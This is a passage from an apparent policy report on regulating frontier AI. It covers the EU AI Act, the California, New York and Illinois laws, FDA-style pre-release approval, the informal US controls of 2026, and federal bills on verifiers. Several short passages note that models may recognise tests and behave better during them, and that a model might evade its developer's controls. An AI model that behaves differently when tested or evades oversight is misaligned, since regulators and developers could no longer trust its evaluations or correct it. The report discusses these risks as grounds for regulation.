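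European product law combines the forms by dividing the drafting between legislators and engineers. The legislation contains essential requirements, which briefly state the result a product must achieve. The European Commission then asks the European standards organisations, in which companies do much of the technical work, to write standards with measurements and test methods. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard, any maker who follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). A maker may use another method but must then show that it meets the requirements.

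The procedure for showing this is called conformity assessment. For most ordinary goods, the maker tests the product, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. For some riskier goods, a government-designated outside testing organisation must check the work first. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes the European regime for AI as relying on the manufacturer's own declaration of conformity. That is right for most high-risk AI systems, though some biometric systems and AI inside products such as medical devices sometimes need an outside check.

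A declaration works well when the standard behind it is good. If a toymaker signs a false one, an inspector can buy the toy and repeat the test. For AI, the difficulty has been getting the standards written. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards weren't ready. The amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other European safety laws already cover.

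So a legislature that adopts this method has to decide what happens if the engineers finish the standards late. The EU chose to delay the duties. It could instead have let the essential requirements apply on time without standards, leaving companies to work out for themselves what the law required. For a catastrophic risk the second choice seems better, because a catastrophe could happen before the standards are finished, and the few companies concerned can afford the legal advice.

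### The AI Act's duties for the largest models

The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that general-purpose AI resembles a service more than a product, and the AI Act treats it separately. Developers don't put a CE mark on a model. CSIS lists four special duties for developers of models that pose systemic risk: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure. These developers must also provide the technical documentation and copyright policy that the Act requires for general-purpose models without systemic risk.

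The Act states the four duties as principles, without saying how many tests are enough or how much risk may remain. Legislators left those details to a *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted with advice from companies, campaigners and researchers. Companies can choose whether to sign it.

A company that signs the code's chapter on safety and security promises to write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For each model, the company must consider at least four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines tiers of risk and says in advance what would make a risk unacceptable. Before release, it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error, and reports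 its reasoning to the AI Office. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

The code also requires outside evaluation, with two exceptions. Companies complained during the drafting that this requirement went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the code's working group on reducing technical risks, answered that companies should not "grade their own homework". According to CSIS, a developer may skip outside evaluation if it can't find suitable experts, or if the model is similar to one that already counts as safe enough. A developer could use the similarity exception to avoid outside evaluation through a series of small upgrades, so the AI Office should compare each new model with the last one that outsiders examined.

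Signing the code gives a developer less legal protection than following a published European standard, because signing creates no presumption of conformity. A signatory may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but only until a standard exists. A developer that refuses to sign must still meet the same four duties and show the Commission another adequate means of doing so, which answers part of the usual complaint about voluntary codes.

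The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the 2026 amendments did not postpone them. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the European market before August 2025. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

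### California, New York and Illinois

After the fight over SB 1047, American state legislators moved toward transparency and away from liability, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing the same core template. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

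The template starts with the safety framework. In the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include its capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased models against theft. The law sets no minimum for any of the ten. A developer could set its threshold for biological danger so high that no model would reach it for years and still have a compliant framework, as long as it described the threshold honestly.

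| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety standard | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year from 2028 |
| When a release can break the law | If the developer breaches its own framework or omits the required report | Much the same | The same, or if the developer has no disclosure statement on file |
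| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

None of the three laws forbids releasing a model because it is too dangerous. New York came closest with the version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025, which prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was the old American product-safety test, but the state removed it when it amended the Act to follow California's wording.

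A release can still be unlawful indirectly. If a developer promises in its framework not to release any model above a certain threshold without a particular safeguard, releasing one without it breaks SB 53. But the developer can change its framework, and the law allows it 30 days to publish a material change and a justification. A company could raise its threshold on 1 June, release the model on 2 June and publish the change at the end of the month. The release itself would probably be lawful, though the company would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment with the model, and leaving the old threshold on its website in the meantime might count as a misleading statement.

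The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed, prohibits large developers from developing, releasing or operating a frontier model in the state from January 2027 unless they have a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, but nothing about the model's safety. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

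The audit is the more important addition. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as the first annual independent audit of large frontier developers required by any American law. The engrossed bill bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and forbids payment that depends on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report. These rules should catch a developer that ignores its own framework. But the bill has the auditor check only compliance with the framework, not its quality, so a developer that fully complied with a weak framework would pass.

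The penalties are small for companies of this size. According to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, and New York also cut its maximums tenfold. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of California's law to technology industry lobbying. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was spending $1 million on computing about every 15 minutes. By contrast, a developer with $20 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to $600 million for breaching its duties under the AI Act. California could count several violations in one release, but SB 53 doesn't explain how to count them, and only the attorney general can bring a case.

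Companies also face non-financial pressure. A lawsuit by a state attorney general would embarrass a company that markets itself as trustworthy, and SB 53 protects employees who report violations. These pressures work best against companies that care about their reputation, but those may not be the companies most likely to release a dangerous model.

### Who should write the standard

In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate (ARI, 2026). They wanted any federal law to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. They cited whistleblowers' accounts and that summer's incidents with AI agents, and argued that technology companies have repeatedly shown they can't be trusted to write rules for their own products. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE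 Act, was one of five people who signed individually.

The letter is right about the incentives in these laws. Once a framework is binding, a developer can be fined for falling short of its promises, so a lawyer would suggest promising less. Competition also encourages weaker commitments. *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits*, a post on LessWrong, argues that voluntary commitments are already weakening because each company fears losing ground to rivals, and that more goodwill or transparency wouldn't solve the problem.

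Evidence about the quality of the developers' own work is weaker. CSIS cites a 2025 Future of Life Institute index in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The institute also signed the letter to the Senate, and the index predates all three laws.

Defenders of the state laws reply that governments don't yet know enough to write the standard themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 (lead writer Scott Singer), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies, which hold much of the expertise, design the safety practices and disclose their reasons, while public bodies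 check the claims. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047.

The report on SB 53 treats the law as unfinished. It predicts that incidents like the break-ins of 2026 will become more frequent and more serious, and it calls for California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models. It leaves some questions to the state, including how detailed a framework has to be.

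John Bailey, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, reaches a similar view from a position more sceptical of regulation. He would begin with mandatory transparency, because detailed rules can't keep up with AI and because transparency holds developers to their own safety commitments. A legal requirement is a real improvement on a blog post that a company can delete. Companies accept such laws because the commitments are their own. Zimmermann (2026), in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill.

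Regulators' lack of expertise is a good reason not to write detailed rules, but it doesn't justify letting developers set the standard. Schuett and colleagues started from the same premise and concluded that the law should impose principles and regulators should judge whether companies meet them, because they thought regulators were better at judging than at drafting. Under the state laws, regulators do neither. An official can ask whether a developer followed its framework, but not whether the framework was adequate, even if its thresholds are too high. In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature said that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks, but it didn't make such care a duty.

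ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes using developers' knowledge without leaving the final decision to them. Developers would still write their own frameworks, but the frameworks would have to meet federal standards, and the government would examine them. Private verifiers would contribute what they learned to the next revision of the standards, so the regulator could start with rough standards and improve them. The obvious weakness is that standards revised every year or two could always be out of date if AI takes over more of AI research. ARI would therefore require developers to report every quarter on how far they have automated their research, and to report any material change within four business days.

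More simply, a state could keep all of SB 53 and add a duty that a framework must be adequate to keep catastrophic risk within a limit set by the legislature. It would enforce this principle by giving an agency the power to order changes to inadequate frameworks. The framework duty applies only to large developers. They would complain that they couldn't know in advance what "adequate" meant. That would be a serious objection for a small company, but large developers can ask the agency before they train a model and have the money to be cautious in the meantime.

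A state standard need not conflict with a later federal one. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states already let developers meet certain duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard. California's provision covers only incident reporting, so the legislature would have to extend it to frameworks.

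The agency would also need people who can read a framework and tell whether its thresholds are too high. Few people can do this, and the companies want them too. Of those who worked on the Carnegie report, Michael Chen has since joined the California emergency office that receives developers' reports under SB 53, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has gone to OpenAI.

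## Approving a model before release

The laws in California, New York and Illinois let a developer release a frontier model without approval, as long as it has completed the required paperwork. An approval rule would keep the model off the market until a public body had examined evidence of its safety and agreed to the release. If the evidence was weak or missing, the developer would have to wait, whereas under American consumer law a regulator seeking a ban would lose in that situation.

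The United States has required government review of new drugs before they are sold since 1938, and most proposals for approving AI models borrow from drug regulation or aircraft certification.

### How drug approval works

In 1937 S.E. Massengill, an American drug company, began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. The company's laboratory had checked the liquid's flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, an antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people (Salvador, *Certified Safe*, 2024). Congress then required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

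The 1938 law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to object to a new drug, and if it didn't, the company could start selling. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept thalidomide off the American market in the early 1960s by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects, mostly in countries that had allowed it. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days, required the FDA's explicit approval before a drug could be sold, and required companies to show that their drugs worked.

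Approval by silence could easily come back with AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing center, would have to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the deadline passed before the evaluation was finished. The institute points out that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. A legislature worried about catastrophe should make the model wait when the agency misses a deadline, and should give the agency enough staff that it rarely misses one.

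A drug company needs the FDA's permission before it gives a new drug to people and again before it sells the drug. In between, the company runs trials that usually start with a few dozen volunteers and end with hundreds or thousands of patients. FDA staff reanalyse the data and inspect factories and trial sites, but they don't run their own trials. They then approve the drug or tell the company what is missing. An approval covers stated uses and doses, and the company may have to keep studying the drug after it goes on sale.

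Salvador proposes a similar sequence for AI models, taking most of the details from the way the FAA certifies aircraft types.

| Step | New drug | Frontier model under Salvador's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Before the first trial on people | Before any training run above a large compute threshold |
| Evidence | Trials on growing numbers of people | Experiments that the developer plans for each of the regulator's requirements |
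| Independent check | FDA staff reanalyse the data and inspect sites | The regulator monitors training and verifies the experiments |
| Decision | Approval for stated uses, or refusal | Permission to deploy once the model meets every requirement |
| Conditions | Label, dose and follow-up studies | Limits on deployment, and continuing safety and security measures |

Suppose a developer wants to sell a model to biology laboratories. Before training starts, it tells the regulator how large the model will be, what it expects the model to be able to do at each stage, and how it will protect the model file from theft. During training, the regulator sets requirements, including that the model must not make it much easier for a novice to produce a pathogen. The developer proposes an experiment in which 200 students attempt a harmless task that needs the same skills, half of them with the model and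 half with only a search engine. If 10 of the 100 students without the model succeed and 30 of the 100 with it do, the model has tripled a novice's chance of success and fails the requirement.

The regulator can approve a release with restrictions. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a range of outcomes that depend on the assessed risk, from release without restrictions to no release. The developer might release the laboratory model only to customers whose identity it has checked, and the regulator could revisit the decision if someone later discovered a new capability.

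Regulators can check a developer's test results faster for AI than for drugs. A second drug trial can take years, but a regulator with access to a model can repeat many of the developer's computer tests in a few days and add others that the developer hasn't seen.

A drug company can challenge the FDA's refusal to approve a drug by asking for a hearing and then going to a federal appeals court. Outsiders have a much harder time challenging an approval. In 2024 the US Supreme Court dismissed a case that a group of doctors had brought over the FDA's rules for the abortion drug mifepristone, because the rules had not injured the doctors. People at risk from an AI catastrophe would have the same problem, since by the time they could show an injury, it would be too late for a lawsuit to help. A legislature could let a public official, such as a state attorney general, appeal against approvals on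 their behalf.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

The proposals differ in how much they expect from approval. Salvador sets out a full procedure but lists serious obstacles, including the lack of reliable experiments and the risk that developers use unapproved models internally. Anderljung and 23 colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, put safety standards and reporting first, and treat a requirement for official permission as one of several ways to enforce them. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful. They argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier AI, partly because it is hard to say what the product is.

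An approved drug keeps the same molecule for years, but a developer can retrain an AI model or connect it to a web browser within a week of approval, and a customer can adapt it further. Drug law offers a partial precedent, since manufacturers need the FDA's agreement before making major changes to how they produce a drug but can report minor ones afterward. An AI regulator could require a new approval when a developer adds substantial training, removes a safeguard or gives the model new ways to act, while letting developers change the model's tone freely. Small updates would still be a problem, because fifty of them could add up to a different model.

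Researchers also have no agreed trial for the worst dangers. A drug trial works because one patient's reaction is evidence of how the next patient will react. The experiment with the 200 students measures something similar for one kind of misuse, but nobody can give a model to half the world's countries and compare the number of catastrophes. Even a long run of safe tests can't show that failures are rare enough when the harm could be this severe. Carpenter and Ezell add that regulators are uncertain about what the harms might be as well as how likely they are, and that the harms can spread. Most of the victims, unlike patients, would not have agreed to the risk.

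Unlike a drug, a model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested, and it may behave better when it does. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. A regulator should therefore give less weight to a good result when there are signs that the model recognised the test. A bad result should still count in full, because a model that gives a tester working instructions for a weapon has shown that it can produce them.

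An AI approval would show the public that a model had passed a filter, but it could not mean what a drug approval means. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes CAISI's possible role as this kind of filter. Whether the filter is worth having depends on how often it wrongly approves or rejects models.

### What the mistakes would cost

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Developers submit 50 models a year, roughly the number of new drugs that the FDA approves. Of these models, 2 percent are unsafe, which is one a year. The regulator's test catches 80 percent of unsafe models and wrongly fails 10 percent of safe ones. In an average year:

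unsafe models stopped = 1 × 0.8 = 0.8

unsafe models released = 1 × 0.2 = 0.2

safe models delayed = 49 × 0.1 = 4.9

The regulator fails 5.7 models a year, and about six in seven of these are safe. Most developers who complained about a failed test would be right that their model is safe, but the regulator could not tell which ones.

The test passes 44.3 models a year, of which 44.1 are safe and 0.2 are unsafe. A model that passes therefore has a 0.45 percent chance of being unsafe (0.2 ÷ 44.3). If an unsafe model does $1 trillion of harm, the expected loss from each approval is about $4.5 billion.

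Even so, this imperfect test would prevent an expected $800 billion of harm a year, so it is worth having unless each delay to a safe model costs more than about $163 billion. That figure assumes an unsafe model does $1 trillion of damage. If it does only $1 billion, the lowest amount that counts as catastrophic in California, the break-even cost of a delay falls to $163 million, and a few months without a leading model could easily cost its users more than that. The calculation also assumes that every unsafe model on the market does the harm. If only 1 in 100 does, the break-even cost in the trillion-dollar case is about $1.6 billion.

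These figures would worsen most if models could recognise tests and behave safely during them. If the test caught only 20 percent of unsafe models as a result, a model that passed would have a 1.8 percent chance of being unsafe, only slightly below the 2 percent chance before testing. The regulator would still delay 4.9 safe models a year.

Adding a second test with the same accuracy helps, but the regulator has to decide what to do when the two disagree.

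| Rule | Unsafe models released per year | Safe models delayed per year |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 1 | 0 |
| One test | 0.2 | 4.9 |
| Two tests, and a model must pass both | 0.04 | 9.3 |
| Two tests, and a model must pass at least one | 0.36 | 0.5 |

For a trillion-dollar harm, requiring a model to pass both tests is clearly better. It prevents another $160 billion of expected harm a year and delays about four additional safe models. These figures hold only if the tests fail independently, but two laboratories that draw on the same list of questions will tend to miss the same dangerous models.

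### Informal approval in the United States in 2026

In 2026 the federal government began deciding which models could go on sale, although Congress had passed no law for this purpose. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at hacking computer systems. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how the White House, which had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI, then sharply changed its attitude.

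The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes what followed. On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order on AI, which stated that the relevant section did not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model. Export controls normally limit what companies may supply to foreigners, but these forced both models out of public use altogether.

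OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June it gave access only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI said officials had asked for the limited release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. In early August officials reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for releasing frontier models, but they did not publish it.

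The return of Anthropic's models is harder to trace. The company was selling the Fable line to the public again by November, when it released Claude Fable 5.2. The Center for American Progress, writing in August, doesn't say when the controls ended or what conditions Anthropic had to meet.

The government has since become more involved. The White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

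The government had a serious security reason to act in June. If criminals and foreign spies can use a model that finds security flaws faster than defenders can repair them, much of the damage may happen within weeks, and Congress rarely passes a law that quickly. Giving a model to selected partners first lets some defenders fix their systems before attackers get it. Even the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that strongly criticises the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

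The think tank objects to an approval system with no published rules. A developer can't prepare evidence for a test it hasn't seen, and it has little basis for an appeal if officials call the arrangement voluntary. The think tank imagines a president who names one party's national committee as a "trusted partner" before an election and leaves out the other, or who holds back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family has invested. These abuses are hypothetical, but Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court over the government's attempt to label it a supply chain risk. The court fight doesn't show that the export controls were retaliation, but nobody outside the government can rule that out while the reasons for the controls are secret.

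The informal system also covered too little. It controlled when the public could use a model, but the break-ins that developers disclosed that summer happened during their own tests.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the executive branch temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. By December, Congress had several more detailed proposals to consider.

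### Four federal proposals

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to the Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and their Republican colleague Celeste Maloy. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she first introduced in July with a Republican colleague. All three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford report, and none would override stronger state laws. A fourth text is a draft that Anthropic circulated to members of Congress and Politico published in October.

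The four differ most in what happens if nobody can prove anything.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs approval before it can release a model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The model must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
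| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators who certify themselves | The government must persuade a judge that the model is dangerous |

(An independent verification organisation is a private body, licensed by government, that audits a developer's safety work.)

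A model might help testers with some steps toward a biological weapon, while experts disagree about whether a novice could complete the rest. The MONITOR Act would let the regulator withhold approval until the developer settled the question. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, the outcome would depend on how officials had written the standard, which might say how much help is too much. The question would also arise earlier under the draft, which requires testing before the company uses the model internally.

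The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the July version, which had no approval step. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model by finding that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that was present or impending. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court. With experts divided, the Secretary might be able to suspend a model for the first 45 days but would struggle to defend a final order.

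The July version also deemed a developer's precautions acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This is close to the balancing test for lawnmowers, except that nobody can calculate the benefits or the risk for a new model. It would also let a very useful model pose more risk than a less useful one, even if the danger fell mostly on third parties.

Of the proposals, Anthropic's draft bill would make it hardest to stop a model. The government could act only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above California's threshold for a catastrophe, according to Politico's account as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.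 According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the department would then have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Given the evidence in the example, the government would probably lose.

The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. A court that considered only the harm from blocking the model could hardly apply even the ordinary test for a consumer product, which compares the two. The draft would also override the state laws on frontier AI and prevent the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for safe models or for evaluators.

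Anthropic's spokesperson called its proposals sensible, and the company had an obvious reason to want a judge involved after the Commerce Department's actions in June. A court would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked. But judges can provide that protection after an order as well as before it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act let the government act first and then required it to justify its action quickly, which seems better for a danger that may be days away. Hashim reports that Anthropic's head of federal affairs has since said the wording on state law was too imprecise and would change, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

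The SAFE AI Act draft has a different weakness, which is that routine testing would start late. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, developers would not face routine testing until the middle of 2028. Stronger state laws could apply in the meantime, because the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the bill as a minimum that states can add to.

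### Government testers or private verifiers

The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on private verifiers, while the SAFE AI Act draft relies on civil servants. Schiff wrote in September that one of the most promising ideas was to place "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. That description does not specify who would employ the monitors.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private verifiers instead of simply funding CAISI, because the tests for catastrophic risk "don't exist yet". It argues that competing firms are more likely than a single agency to invent good tests, and can pay more for the few people who understand these models. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* expects reputation, competition and the fear of losing a licence to keep the verifiers honest.

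ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* draws the opposite conclusion from the same immaturity. Because no market in independent testing exists yet, it proposes that the government do the testing at first and gradually hand it over to private firms it has approved, while keeping the authority to step in. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that government testing could be faster and more independent than a private system, since there are only about five leading laboratories to cover. Government testers can also see secret intelligence about which groups are trying to build weapons.

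The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of delegating certification work to a manufacturer. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of this work on its behalf, and Boeing's employees did so for the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the FAA had delegated too much to oversee the company properly. The committee also disclosed a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, in which 39 percent of respondents reported perceiving potential undue pressure.

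Salvador presents the FAA as a great success, noting that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That figure leaves out both 737 MAX crashes because they happened abroad, even though the FAA had certified the aircraft.

Independent verifiers would be safer than Boeing's arrangement because they would not be employees of the company they were checking, but they would still depend on it for business. Under Anthropic's draft, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but an evaluator known for failing models might not get another contract. Because the evaluators would certify themselves, the lawyer Charlie Bullock expects them to compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was stricter. The government would license verifiers and Congress's auditors would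 report annually on their independence, though each developer would still choose its own verifier.

The threat of losing a licence deters verifiers less when failures are rare. Suppose a verifier's licence is worth $200 million, one client pays it $10 million a year, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that anyone finds out if it passes a model it should have failed. Its expected loss from passing the model is $2 million, much less than the client pays in a year. Now suppose the regulator secretly retests one model in five and catches 80 percent of the bad ones it retests. The chance of exposure rises to at least 16 percent and the expected loss to at least $32 million, so the verifier does better by being honest.

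Private verification therefore depends on government testers who are good enough to catch the verifiers' mistakes, which the FAA lacked with the 737 MAX. A legislature that wants private verifiers should build up CAISI first, and have the regulator assign a verifier to each developer, with the fee going through the government. However, a president may put pressure on civil servants, as the events of 2026 suggest. Publishing the standards and results would help with that, and a law letting private verifiers publicly disagree with official findings could help too.

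### Slower innovation and protected incumbents

Any approval system will delay some models that would have done only good. A drug can lose ten months to an FDA review and still have years of sales ahead, but a rival may overtake a frontier model in that time. Officials also have reason to be too cautious. They may face a congressional hearing if they approve a product that kills people, whereas patients who die waiting for a good product seldom know it existed. In the illustrative calculation, six out of seven failed models were safe, and an overly cautious regulator would raise that share.

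Critics also worry that approval protects the largest companies. If approval costs $20 million, it adds 2 percent to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to develop and doubles the cost of one that took $20 million. Salvador notes that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly supported approval, and a suspicious reader could infer that they expected to gain from it. Anthropic's 2026 draft is evidence against this, since it would make models very hard to block, and a company that saw approval mainly as protection from competitors would not have written it.

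Legislators can limit the effect on small companies by exempting them. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years had to hire a verifier to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Such a rule would burden incumbents and help their challengers. As with other thresholds based on company size, the exemption should end when a company's model reaches a capability that has already led the regulator to restrict another company's model.

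Approving a model in stages would reduce the harm from delay for everyone. A developer could supply a few hundred vetted customers while testing continued, then release the model to the public if nothing went wrong, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 over twelve days. Officials would learn more from real use than from another month of laboratory testing, and safe models would start earning money sooner. This does not work for an open-weight model, because the first customers could pass it on. The regulator therefore has to settle every question about its release before anyone downloads it.

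## Licensing companies and users, and setting rules for use

Approval determines whether a product can be sold at all. Some products are useful enough to sell but too dangerous to sell to everyone, so the law also requires the people who buy or handle them to have a license. Under a rule like this, a hospital's security team could legally use a model that an anonymous customer could not. In 2026 developers began selling their most capable models in roughly this way, though no statute required it.

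### How the law sells pesticides, explosives and drugs

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classifies some American pesticides as restricted-use, which means that only a certified applicator, or someone working under the direct supervision of one, may apply them. The certification is in effect a licence, and states usually run it. Where the EPA runs it, eCFR's *EPA-administered applicator certification programs* requires certification for each category of work, and EPA (2024) sets a minimum age of 18 for commercial applicators. Dealers must record each buyer's name, address and certification number, along with the product, quantity and date, and keep the record for two years. Under the U.S. Code's *Pesticide recordkeeping*, applicators must also record what they applied, how much, when and where.

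The EPA can revoke the certification of a pesticide applicator who ignores the label or falsifies records, and can suspend it immediately if public health requires it. A commercial applicator who knowingly violates the law faces up to a year in prison and a $25,000 fine, while a private applicator, usually a farmer, faces up to 30 days and $1,000, according to EPA's *Criminal Provisions of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA)*.

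Pesticide certification focuses mostly on competence, because most people who misuse a pesticide do so by mistake. Explosives licensing also tries to exclude people who might do harm on purpose. In the United States, *18 USC 843* requires applicants to submit fingerprints and photographs of the people in charge and the names of all employees who will handle explosives. An inspector usually has to confirm that the storage is secure. The government refuses licences to felons, fugitives and several other groups. A licence lasts up to three years.

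Congress added some of these checks only in 2002. ATF (2003), a newsletter from the federal agency that regulates explosives, explains that before then, people who bought and used explosives within their home state needed no federal permit, and nobody ran background checks on blasters, warehouse staff or drivers. An AI developer would leave a similar gap if it vetted a customer's company but not the employees who have the passwords.

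Explosives licence holders must record how much explosive entered and left each store by the end of the next business day, according to ATF's *Explosives Questions and Answers*. They must also count their stock at least once a year and keep records for five years. Dealing in explosives without a licence can bring up to ten years in prison under *Title 18 United States Code*. Counting stock can reveal a theft because the stolen explosives are missing from the store. Someone who steals an AI model copies the file and leaves the original in place, so the developer has to detect the copying itself.

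Some chemicals with ordinary household uses can also be used to make bombs, which makes them a closer match for AI. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) bans members of the public from buying or possessing such chemicals above set concentrations. A member state may license individuals to have somewhat stronger versions, after considering their need, criminal record and storage arrangements, and whether a weaker product would work. Businesses need no licence, but the seller must ask who they are, what trade they are in and what they want the chemical for. The seller must also judge whether the use fits the trade, and keep the answers for 18 months. Sellers must report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours, even if they refused the sale. Warning signs include a customer who can't explain the purchase or insists on paying with a lot of cash. Each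 member state sets its own penalties.

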